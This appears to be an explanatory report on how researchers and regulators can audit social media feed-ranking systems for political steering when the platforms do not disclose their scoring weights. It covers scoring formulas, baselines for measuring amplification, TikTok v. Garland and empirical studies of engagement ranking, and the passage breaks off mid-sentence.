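# Auditing recommender systems for political steering when the optimised objective is undisclosed

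## How a feed is ranked and what companies leave undisclosed

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts or videos a social media service shows each user. TikTok's For You page, Instagram Feed and the For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter) all depend on one. These systems therefore help determine how much political content a person sees, and from which side. Researchers, regulators and journalists have tried for years to establish whether particular feeds favour a party or a cause, usually without knowing the exact quantity the company built its system to maximise.

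Auditing a feed for political steering involves three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether users see more content from one political side than from the other. The second is what causes any imbalance, which can come from what people post, what they like to watch, or the ranking itself. The third is whether anyone built or adjusted the system to produce the imbalance. Even very good evidence that a feed is lopsided may not show why, and identifying the cause may not show whether anyone intended the result.

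### The stages of a feed

The large platforms assemble their feeds in much the same order. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a plain-language guide from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan (2023) judged that the similarities between the platforms far outweigh the differences.

A service holds far too many posts to score each one for each user, so it first uses quick, fairly rough methods to pick a candidate pool of posts to score. On X, the pool combines recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to the documentation that X (2026) publishes with its code, the system finds the second group using two neural networks. One converts the user's history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, the other converts every post into the same kind of list, and the system retrieves the posts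 whose lists best match the user's. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the ranking code that X released in 2025 and put the pool at about 1,700 posts. They also found that X can use settings to change which sources supply the pool and how many posts each contributes. This matters for an audit because a post left out of the pool cannot appear among the ranked posts, however well it would have scored. X also drops some candidates before scoring, including duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

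For every post left in the pool, a machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with it in each of several ways. Engagement is the platforms' term for anything users do with a post that the platform can count, such as watching, liking, replying or reposting. X's documentation lists fifteen predicted actions, which include hostile ones like blocking or reporting as well as friendly ones like following the author. LinkedIn's feed, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), relies among other things on "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time) and on the chance of a like, comment or share.

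These estimates rest mainly on how similar users treated similar posts, and they are rough for any one person. Narayanan noted that users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. Much of an estimate may also describe the user rather than the post, since someone who likes nearly everything gets high predictions for nearly everything. In *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues, engineers at Meta, compared Instagram's predicted chance of a like with the viewer's own past rate of liking and found a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical ordering.

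### The scoring formula

The system now has a dozen or so predictions for each post and needs a single number to sort by. The standard solution is a weighted sum:

S(u,i) = Σₖ wₖ × Pₖ(u,i)

Here u is the user, i is the item (a post or video), and k is a kind of action, such as a like or a reply. The formula has one term for each kind of action. Pₖ(u,i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action k on seeing item i, and the weight wₖ sets how much that action counts. Σ means that each probability is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The total is the score, S(u,i), and a higher score means a higher place in the feed. Instagram, LinkedIn and X all use a formula of this general form, with some variations. Instagram, for instance, multiplies some groups of terms together, and some of its predictions are amounts, such as seconds of viewing, instead of probabilities.

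Changing the weights can change which post ranks first, even when the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. If likes have a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10, A scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and B scores 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34, so B goes first. If both weights are 1, A goes first, with 0.11 to B's 0.07. The two posts tie when a reply counts three times as much as a like; B leads above that ratio and A leads below it.

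Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from deciding what the reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform. Platforms revise that judgement, sometimes drastically. The formula Facebook introduced in 2018, which became public through documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. Narayanan reports that Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 after recognising that the formula was boosting harmful viral posts.

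Weights can also be negative, so that a predicted block or report lowers a post's ranking. In the December 2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick calculated that on X one predicted tap on "not interested" cancelled 78.7 predicted likes.

After scoring posts, X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so that one account cannot fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found a default multiplier of 0.75 for posts from outside the user's network and another of 0.75 for replies, though X could override both in the live system. With both defaults, a reply from outside the network would keep 0.5625 of its score. If post B in the example were such a reply, its score would fall from 0.34 to 0.19, and post A, if it were an ordinary post from a followed account, would rank first with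 0.20. X then removes deleted posts, spam and violent material, and places advertisements and suggested accounts among the remaining posts. LinkedIn's engineers describe their own last step only as "additional business logic".

An observer who sees B ranked below A therefore cannot infer the weights from that order, because the predictions or a late multiplier could also have produced it. If B were missing altogether, the candidate pool or a filter could be the reason.

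### Four things called "the objective"

People who argue about what a feed "optimises for" may mean any of four things, which companies disclose to very different degrees.

The scoring rule is the formula above together with its actual weights. LinkedIn's engineers call it the objective function, and "objective" without a qualifier means the scoring rule here. Its general form is often public. Companies present it in engineering papers, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Companies usually don't disclose the weights. Chen and colleagues describe Instagram's formula at length but don't give the values of its weights. X is now an exception. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that the company added a file with its working weights to its public code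 on 13 August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like and around 5 for a reply, the same one-to-ten ratio as in the worked example.

The prediction model is trained to minimise its own objective, the training loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. For a yes-or-no action, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model put the chance of a like at 0.10, the loss is 2.30 if the user likes the post and 0.11 if the user does not. LinkedIn first trains its model on three weeks of records of posts that members saw, then updates it every day. Because the loss measures only accuracy, doubling the weight on comments would not change the loss on those same records, and a model can predict very accurately in a feed that heavily favours one political side.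 Engineering papers often describe the model's design and the kind of data used to train it, but the behavioural records and the full trained model usually stay inside the company.

Companies use a business measure and an A/B test, not the formula or the loss, to decide which changes to a feed to keep. Engineers give the new version to a random group of users, leave a comparison group on the old one, and see which group does better on a few chosen figures. Chen and colleagues report that engineers at Instagram tune the weights against a small set of "north-star metrics", and that a new term in the formula can go live within hours. They count sessions and daily active users as the core measures of whether people visit and come back.

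In one case, Facebook put a business measure ahead of other considerations. In early 2021 the company trained a model to recognise posts that users in surveys had called bad for the world. The first working version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Narayanan's account of this relies on leaked documents, which is how such details usually become public. Companies name their business measures in general terms and publish few of their tests. By Narayanan's count in 2023, the major platforms had published only two studies of what their own algorithms do.

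Finally, there is the aim of whoever owns or controls the company, which is often revenue. Session length and return visits matter to a company because they represent attention it can sell to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. An owner may also care about satisfied users or civic goals, or want one political side to do better. Owners' public statements about their aims are weak evidence, and the real aim may not be recorded anywhere in the code. A scoring rule can have political effects even if the owner has no political aim. An owner who does want a political tilt could produce it through the candidate pool or the filters without changing the published weights.

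Bekavac and Mayer cite trade secrets and security as reasons for withholding ranking weights, since full disclosure of moderation rules and thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them. Narayanan rejects the commercial argument. Platforms already share their methods at conferences but leave out the details that matter to users and society, and he thinks they could be more open without competitive risk. The concern about gaming is better founded. Four days after X published its weights, Hutchinson's article was already relaying them as guidance on what to post. But knowing that replies count for more does not help a marketer evade a spam filter, so the security argument is a better reason to withhold moderation thresholds than to withhold the weight on a like.

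### What an auditor can go on

There are two common definitions of an algorithm audit. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) adopts one by Metaxa and colleagues, in which auditors query a system repeatedly and systematically and infer its hidden workings from the outputs. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic assessment of a system's negative effects on people's rights and interests, together with the features that give rise to them. The difference matters in practice for political steering because an auditor may be able to show that users in one group see far more hostile content about their own party, but not which part of the system is responsible. The finding could still matter a good deal to an election regulator.

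Auditors can draw on five kinds of evidence:

- Test accounts, known as sock puppets, are profiles that researchers run to imitate users and record what the feed shows them.
- Feeds that real users agree to share show what the system delivers to people with genuine histories and habits.
- Experiments assign people or accounts at random to different feeds or behaviour, so that researchers can trace a difference between the groups to what they changed.
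- Published code lays out the steps and rules of a system, although outsiders cannot confirm that the company runs the same code.
- Internal records, such as logs, test results and staff messages, bear most directly on cause and intention, and outsiders get them only through the company, a regulator, a court or a leak.

Which of these an auditor can use depends on their access. Experiments run by the platform itself give the strongest evidence of cause, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), but they are rare and happen at the company's discretion. The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, and Bekavac and Mayer argue that the provision does not exclude source code. So far, most auditors have worked from outside the companies. Of 176 audit studies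 in a 2025 review cited by Bekavac and Mayer, only one had inspected source code directly, and it dealt with mobile news apps.

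## What counts as political steering, and compared with what

Suppose an auditor records several thousand feeds and finds that 60% of the political posts in them favour one party. Whether this is steering depends on how the auditor defines steering and what share the party would have had otherwise, and there is no agreed answer to either question.

### Skew, amplification and two kinds of steering

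Exposure skew is a difference in how much content from each political side users see, whatever its cause. Someone who follows eight accounts that support Party X and two that support Party Y, and reads their posts in time order, will probably have a skewed feed even though no software ranked the posts.

A ranking system amplifies posts when it gives them more exposure than they would have had in a comparison feed, called the baseline. Amplification need not favour one political side. If a chronological feed would put 10 posts from each party among the first 100 and the ranked feed puts 20 from each, the system has amplified both parties without changing the split between them.

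By-product steering is a political tilt that results from an objective containing no political term. For example, a heavy weight on replies favours whichever party's posts draw more replies, possibly without anyone at the company knowing. Deliberate steering is a tilt that someone built or tuned the system to produce. They might apply a multiplier to one party's posts, or choose an ordinary-looking weight because they know which party it will help.

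Deliberate steering can also leave no visible skew. A company that adds a rule that changes a feed's political split from 60–40 to 50–50 has intervened politically, but an auditor would find an even split.

Steering is harder to classify when a company knows about a political tilt and tolerates it. Suppose an A/B test shows that a new weight increases visits to the app and also moves four in every hundred posts from Party Y to Party X, and the company launches it for the visits. This is still by-product steering, because the tilt was not the reason for the launch. But if the company would have cancelled the launch had the shift favoured Party Y, the steering is deliberate, because the decision depended on which party gained. Only internal records could show which kind of steering occurred.

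### Whether an effect is enough

Some people hold that a systematic effect on what citizens see is enough to count as steering. Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, a policy brief on studies of the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, makes much of the case for this view. It argues that persistent bias in political exposure could be a systemic risk under the EU's DSA, and that platforms should have to examine such bias even where nobody has shown intent. According to the brief, the risk comes more from the bias's possible effects, such as deeper polarisation, than from the bias itself.

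The best argument for the effect view is that a voter who sees half as many of a party's messages before an election has missed the same information whether an engineer planned it or a reply weight caused it. The brief emphasises users who show no interest in politics, who have done nothing to invite a tilt. The effect view is also more practical. Outsiders can record feeds but rarely see internal messages, so a rule that required proof of intent would exclude most tilts and give companies a reason not to check for them.

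Others reserve "steering" for a political rule or a political intention. Their best argument is that every way of ordering posts helps someone. Chronological order, for example, helps whoever posts most often. If any systematic effect counts, every feed steers, and we can no longer use the word to distinguish a company that tuned its system for a party from one that didn't. Political rules and unintended tilts also need different remedies. A company can delete a political rule, but to remove a tilt that arose as a by-product, it must first decide what share each party should have, which is itself a political decision.

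Democracy Reporting International's brief also records the defences that private companies may promote what they like and that a bias everyone can see, as on Donald Trump's Truth Social, is already transparent. Both are arguments that steering is acceptable, not that it did not happen. The DSA does not resolve the dispute, because it requires large platforms to assess risks to elections but, as the brief reads it, does not explicitly require political balance.

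The effect view seems more useful for deciding which feeds a regulator should investigate, and the intention view for assigning blame. The terms "by-product steering" and "deliberate steering" let people make either claim without implying the other.

### Five baselines

A claim about amplification or steering needs a baseline, and each of the common ones rests on a different idea of neutrality.

The simplest baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. One advantage is that users can often switch to it. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed not based on profiling, and a chronological feed is the usual example. The main experiment on X compared a chronological feed with the ranked one. This baseline treats the user's choice of accounts as neutral. But people sometimes follow accounts because the recommender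 suggested them, so earlier ranking affects the comparison, and a party whose supporters post ten times a day gets far more space than one whose supporters post once. A chronological feed is also a poor baseline for TikTok, where users see many videos from accounts they don't follow.

Platform supply is each party's share of all the political posts on the service. An auditor who uses it as the baseline assumes that every post should have the same chance of being shown. That may not be fair to the people posting, because a hundred automated accounts can then outweigh a senator. Ranking also affects supply, because creators make more of whatever gets seen. If a system has favoured one party for years, supply may have shifted to match, and the comparison will then show no difference.

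Outsiders often don't know the supply, which limited an otherwise careful study of YouTube. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes how, in autumn 2020, researchers had 527 users install a browser plug-in that recorded their recommendations. Each participant began at one of 25 videos and followed a fixed rule for 20 steps, such as always clicking the third recommendation. The test therefore used each person's real history but removed their choices along the way. By the end, liberals and conservatives were getting slightly different recommendations, but a larger effect was that everyone's recommendations had moved somewhat to the right, which the researchers call system-wide ideological bias. They could not tell whether YouTube was picking conservative videos from a balanced library, which would be a tilt relative to supply, or sampling fairly from a conservative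 one, which would not.

A third possibility is to estimate what the split would be if the system ranked posts only by predicted engagement. This treats what users react to as the neutral standard, and any remaining difference might point to a political rule. The comparison misses by-product steering, because if angry replies lift Party X in the feed, they lift it in the baseline too. The prediction also depends on the weights. Outsiders have to build their own estimate from public counts of likes and replies, so a remaining difference may only mean that their model is poor.

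Researchers can use mirrored accounts, comparing a test account that supports one party with another that behaves the same way but supports the opposing party. The audit of TikTok before the 2024 US election used this method. Under this comparison, a system is neutral if each account sees as much of its own side as the other does. But one party may have more videos, or supporters who watch them for longer. Researchers must also decide which channel on the left is equivalent to a given channel on the right. A system that showed both accounts only their own side would still pass the test.

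Finally, researchers can ask users what mix of politics they want and use the answers as the standard. The rationale is that people often watch things they would rather have skipped. Facebook saw stated wishes and behaviour conflict when people opened the app less often after it suppressed posts that users had called bad for the world. But stated wishes partly reflect what people are used to seeing. And if a user asks only for posts that praise one party, a completely one-sided feed counts as neutral by this standard.

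Many claims of bias implicitly use a sixth baseline, an even split between the parties. Democracy Reporting International describes a study by the campaign group Global Witness in which simulated users engaged equally with posts from four German parties, yet their TikTok and X feeds favoured the far-right AfD. That is a skew in exposure, but to call it steering, one would also need to know how much each party's supporters were posting and how other users reacted.

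### One feed, several verdicts

In a hypothetical example, a supporter of Party X sees 100 political posts, of which 60 favour Party X and 40 favour Party Y. The table shows the observed 60 minus each baseline.

| Baseline | Expected posts for the user's own side | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts in time order | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Platform supply | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Engagement prediction | 65 | 60 | −5 |
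| Mirrored account | 70 | 60 | −10 |

The same feed favours Party X, favours neither party or disfavours Party X, depending on the row. If the feed is compared with a user's stated preferences, the difference could take almost any value. It would be +10 for a user who wanted an even split and −20 for one who wanted 80 posts from Party X.

The mirrored account belongs to a supporter of Party Y, who sees 70 posts for Party Y and 30 for Party X. Across the two accounts, Party X has 90 posts out of 200, or 45%. A journalist who looked only at the first account would report a lean towards Party X, while one who looked at both would report a lean towards Party Y, even though both had done the arithmetic correctly.

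Two of the baselines together can also separate influences that a single comparison hides:

60 − 50 = (65 − 50) + (60 − 65) = 15 − 5 = 10

On one reading, ranking by engagement adds 15 posts for Party X compared with time order, and something else removes 5. The removal could come from a spam filter, a limit on repeated authors, or a rule that someone wrote to hold Party X back. So a feed that favours Party X compared with time order could still contain deliberate steering against it. The split is only approximate if the ranked feed includes accounts the user doesn't follow, because some of the 15 posts may then come from the larger candidate pool rather than from the scoring.

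An auditor who chooses a baseline after seeing these figures can reach almost any verdict, so it is safer to name one in advance that fits the question. Time order is suitable for measuring what the ranked feed changed for this user, and the engagement prediction for detecting a political rule added on top of ordinary ranking. The auditor should also state the unit, because the +10 in the first row can be reported as ten percentage points or as a 20% increase on 50.

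### Hard cases

Suppose Party X's supporters write 75 of every 100 political posts and the system shows posts in proportion. Users see a large skew, but measured against supply there is no steering of either kind. A similar imbalance in supply may have contributed to the AfD's visibility on TikTok in 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that 9 of its 13 test accounts were shown AfD-related content before any other party's, according to Democracy Reporting International. That content came almost entirely from fan pages, while the first posts from other parties usually came from official accounts. A large network of fan pages could put a party ahead even if the ranking did not favour it, but the finding does not show that this happened.

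If a platform limits how often one author can appear, as X does, a party that relies on a few very prolific accounts will lose more exposure than other parties. That would be by-product steering against the party, even though most users would probably think the rule is fair.

Suppose a platform demotes all political posts equally, so that a feed with 24 posts for Party X and 16 for Party Y now has 12 and 8. Party X still has 60% of the political posts, so a comparison of shares shows no tilt between the parties, even though the platform deliberately targeted politics. The rule may still help one party. Losing half its social media exposure hurts a governing party that appears on television every night less than it hurts a challenger with no other way to reach voters. If the platform adopted the rule to help the governing party, it would count as steering under a definition based on intention,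 but an audit of party shares would not detect it.

A rule about news can have similar effects. Suppose news outlets supply 30 of every 100 posts seen by a typical Party X voter but only 10 of those seen by a Party Y voter, and the platform halves both figures. Party X's voters lose 15 news posts and Party Y's lose 5. Whether this tilts political exposure depends on what the outlets were reporting and what replaces them. If the coverage was balanced and recipes fill the gap, the parties' shares of political exposure may barely change, though Party X's voters now see less news. If Party X's message reaches people mainly through news coverage, the rule is by-product steering against it. If an executive chose the rule because Party X's voters read more news, the same code is deliberate steering.

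### "Covert content manipulation" in *TikTok v. Garland*

American courts have considered a related idea under the name "covert content manipulation". In 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the US operation, which was later sold. The government defended the law by arguing that China could obtain data about some 170 million American users and secretly influence what they saw.

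In its brief to the Supreme Court, the U.S. government (2024) defined the danger of manipulation by who would be behind it and whether they would conceal it, regardless of its political direction. It argued that China might promote anti-China views as readily as pro-China ones, or magnify divisions among Americans. An exposure audit could easily miss such manipulation, since a system adjusted to make both parties' supporters angrier might show each of two mirrored accounts the same share of content from its own side.

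The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that ruled first, accepted both grounds. It held that the law was not an attempt to suppress propaganda, because a new owner could lawfully show the same mix of videos. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied partly on evidence that ByteDance had censored content in other countries at China's demand, and the court accepted the government's prediction that ByteDance would try to comply with similar demands in the United States. The ruling is therefore not evidence that American feeds were skewed.

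In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law because of the data collection alone. It described the government's other interest as preventing a foreign adversary from altering content "in an undetectable manner", but did not decide whether that interest could justify the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome, welcomed this restraint, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

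"Undetectable" is too strong if it refers to what users see. A large change in exposure could show up in recorded feeds if researchers had a good baseline from before the change, though the feeds might not show who made it or why. The government's argument was mostly about inspecting the system. It said that even Oracle, the American company whose cloud stored the recommendation engine, could not effectively monitor source code that was 20 times larger than Windows's and was updated about 1,000 times a day.

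At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument a week before the decision, Justice Elena Kagan had asked whether "covert" just meant that the algorithm was hard to understand, according to the transcript. Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar, for the government, replied that people could not see China "pulling the strings". Kagan pointed out that everybody now knew about China. When Prelogar said that users still could not tell which content China was manipulating, Kagan answered that X, Bluesky and every search engine were "all black boxes" in the same way.

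Prelogar's better answer was that users given a general warning that China could manipulate TikTok still wouldn't know when it was doing so. She compared this to a sign in a shop saying that one of its million products causes cancer. Gorsuch objected that newspapers also make editorial choices their readers can't observe. Prelogar replied that readers expect a newspaper to reflect its publisher's views, whereas TikTok's users believe that its recommendations arise organically.

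Manipulation can therefore be covert even when everyone knows the ranking is secret, if "covert" describes a particular intervention and not the ranking as a whole. Users may know that TikTok's formula is undisclosed and that ByteDance controls it, without knowing that someone lowered posts about a protest in the ranking this week. Kagan's objection rules out secrecy alone as a useful test, but not this narrower meaning.

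The narrower meaning also applies to American companies. Justice Samuel Alito asked about an American corporation that used a platform to undermine the country in the same ways, and Prelogar agreed that this would be an entirely different case. The legal distinction she defended therefore depended on a foreign adversary's control and not on concealment alone.

Jeffrey Fisher, the lawyer for a group of TikTok creators, argued that control could not be the whole explanation either. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Supreme Court Oral Argument on TikTok*, he tells Justice Amy Coney Barrett that a foreign country rearranging cat and dance videos would hardly threaten national security, so the government must be worried about the content users would see. If he is right, anyone alleging harm from manipulation still needs to say how that content would differ from some baseline.

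Secrecy is also separate from whether steering is deliberate or a by-product. An undisclosed weight on replies can tilt a feed politically without anyone at the company knowing about the tilt. An owner who published a scoring bonus for Party X would be steering deliberately but openly.

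## How ranking for engagement can tilt politics without a political rule

A like usually means approval, but people reply both to posts they enjoy and to posts that make them furious. A formula that gives points for predicted replies rewards both kinds of post. This alone can change the politics of a feed, and change it more for one party's supporters than for the other's, even if the recommender's objective has no political term.

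### The feedback loop

The process can start when a supporter of Party Y sees a post in which a Party X politician mocks a policy she cares about, and she angrily replies that he is lying. The platform records a reply. At the next update, the prediction model raises its estimate that she will reply to similar posts, such as those by the same politician, on the same subject, or popular with other people who argue with him. These posts then score higher, and more of them appear in her feed. This gives her more occasions to get angry, and each new reply is further evidence for the model's estimate.

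On X, her reply can also change the candidate pool, letting in posts by Party X politicians she has never heard of.

### Two parties under one formula

The effect on the parties is easiest to see if their supporters differ in only one way. Both parties post equally often. Everyone likes 10% of the posts they see from their own side and 1% of those from the other side, and replies to 1% of those from their own side. But Party X's supporters reply to 1% of the opposing posts they see, while Party Y's supporters reply to 3%. As in the earlier scoring example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply 10.

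A post from the user's own side then scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 for supporters of either party. An opposing post scores 1 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11 for a Party X supporter, but 1 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.31 for a Party Y supporter.

For simplicity, this example assumes that each side's posts fill places in the feed in proportion to their score. (A real system sorts the posts, but individual posts vary so much that the side with the higher average will usually get more places.) Of every 100 political posts they see, Party X's supporters get 35 from the other side, and Party Y's supporters get 61. If the system had assumed, before learning anyone's habits, that everybody replied to 2% of opposing posts, both groups would have seen 51.

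The table shows the result for three weights on replies, assuming the two groups are the same size and see equal numbers of political posts.

| Weight on a reply | Party X posts per 100 seen by its own supporters | Party X posts per 100 seen by Party Y's supporters | Party X's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 61 | 63% |
| 1 | 85 | 27 | 56% |
| 0 | 91 | 9 | 50% |

With a weight of 10, Party X gets 63% of all political exposure under a formula that mentions neither party. If the two groups swapped reply rates, Party Y would get the 63%. Much of Party X's extra exposure is to people who read its posts to disagree with them, so it may not win the party any votes. Removing replies from the formula makes the overall split even, but about nine in ten posts each person sees then come from their own side.

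In this example, the feedback loop stops once the model correctly estimates that the user replies to 3% of the opposing posts she sees, because showing her more of them does not raise the estimate. Her feed keeps shifting only if exposure changes her habits. If weeks of provocation made her reply to 4% of opposing posts, their score would rise to 0.41 and they would fill 67 of every 100 places in her feed.

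### Stated values and promoted posts on X

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such a loop in real feeds. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that copied their For You feed and the posts of the accounts they followed, so the researchers could see which of those posts the ranking promoted.

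The researchers compared the promoted posts with each user's own values, using a standard list of 19 basic values from psychology, including tradition, caring and societal security. Participants stated how much each value mattered to them, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which are −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

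People tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between users' values and those in the posts of followed accounts was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. But users' values correlated at −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted. The mismatch was stronger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlations were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The ranking most strongly promoted posts expressing obedience to rules, societal security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing care for others.

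To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues examined participants' activity on X over the next 24 hours. Both parties' supporters tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The researchers suggest that Democrats more often argue with posts whose values they reject, and that the system responds by showing them more of those posts.

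The mismatch is better established than this explanation. The behavioural data cover 961 interactions by 149 people, and the finding about replies depends on about 65 replies split between two parties. The researchers collected each feed only once, so they could not watch a loop develop, and they acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test. A ranking that promoted posts emphasising tradition and security equally for everyone might also suit Republicans better, whether because such posts attract more engagement across X or because someone had chosen to boost them. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein suggested that X may carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats may engage more with posts they disagree with.

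Stanford HAI's coverage of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts suggest the opposite. The study also did not measure anger or count posts from each party, so it shows a political difference in how well feeds match users' values, which is not quite the same as a skew in which party's posts users see.

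### An answer from inside X

Nikita Bier, who had been X's head of product, responded within a day of publication. *Head of Product at X steps down* (Hutchinson, 2026) had reported less than two weeks earlier that he was leaving the job but staying as an adviser. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger), and that the team had known this. But he said it was "no longer true". In July 2026 the team had multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and he said this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

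Bier could see the system's scores and test results, so his statement is better evidence about the cause than anything in the feeds. It supports the researchers' suspicion about replies but does not confirm that Democrats were worse affected. Bier also had an interest in calling the problem solved, and he gave no data for the improvement.

The change also seems narrower than "no longer true" implies. In the weights X published in August, a reply still counted about ten times as much as a like. If the boost multiplies the reply term in the example above, a post by a friend on the user's own side scores 0.10 + 15 × 10 × 0.01 = 1.60, compared with 0.31 for a provocative stranger's post. But a post by a friend who supports the other party, with a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.01 + 15 × 10 × 0.03 = 4.51. Such a formula would lead users to argue less with strangers and more with friends.

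If Bier's account is accurate, the researchers correctly inferred part of X's objective from outside, but X changed that part a month before they published. The feeds they studied were almost two years old by then, and the reply weight they cited was even older. A system can also change during a study. Facebook made several temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the 2020 US election, and *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises Guess and colleagues for not accounting for these changes in a study of Facebook's feed.

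An audit finding therefore needs a date, as an opinion poll does. The feeds from autumn 2024 are good evidence of what some Americans saw on X in the weeks before the presidential election, but not of what X shows people now.

### Hostility, and what users say they want

A post can express values a reader rejects and still not be hostile. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured hostility directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 Twitter users' ranked feeds, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet, including whether its author was expressing hostility towards a political side and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

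The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers for the chronological tweets were spread. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 for each). Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed much more anger (0.75). After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the opposing side (0.17) and slightly better about their own. Both left-leaning and right-leaning users saw more partisan and more hostile tweets, so ranking for engagement can make a feed more divisive without favouring either party.

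Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. People therefore seem to have spent more time on a feed whose political tweets they said they liked less.

One remedy is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then choosing each user's top ten from the roughly twenty available. The new feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked ones. Partisanship fell mainly because the feeds included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

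A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result, since the engagement ranking had already picked about half of the tweets in this one, and users might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were more of them. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones also reduced attacks on the other side, without making the feed more one-sided.

In experiments with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set how much weight their feed gave to different values. The resulting feeds matched the users' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Epstein, who worked on both projects, told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", though he speculated that many people care about seeing diverse content.

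### How ranking changes what people post

Ranking can also change what people post, because those who want an audience notice which of their posts spread. If a politician's careful explanation gets 20 replies and an insult gets 2,000, the next post is more likely to be an insult. Even users who have switched to a chronological feed will see it.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes ranking by engagement as a "selection environment" that gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. He thinks this can explain how the long-term risks can be serious even though some experiments have found weak effects. For example, when Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election, several political attitudes did not measurably change over three months. Such an experiment changes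 the feed for some users while everyone else keeps writing for the ordinary ranked feed, so it cannot show how posts would change if everyone's ranking changed.

The same process can make an audit understate the effect of ranking. If 20 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed are hostile and the ranked feed contains 30, an auditor finds a difference of 10. Once posters have learned what gets replies, the figures might be 30 and 35, which halves the difference even though both feeds have become more hostile. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their comparison.

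Changes in what people post could also favour a party if its politicians and supporters adapt to the ranking faster or are more willing to provoke. That would be by-product steering even if the ranking treated every post alike. Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure the size of any of these effects.

### A boost that outlasted its purpose

A recommender also learns from the platform's own interventions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, stopping the boost for each user once they had been shown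 one.

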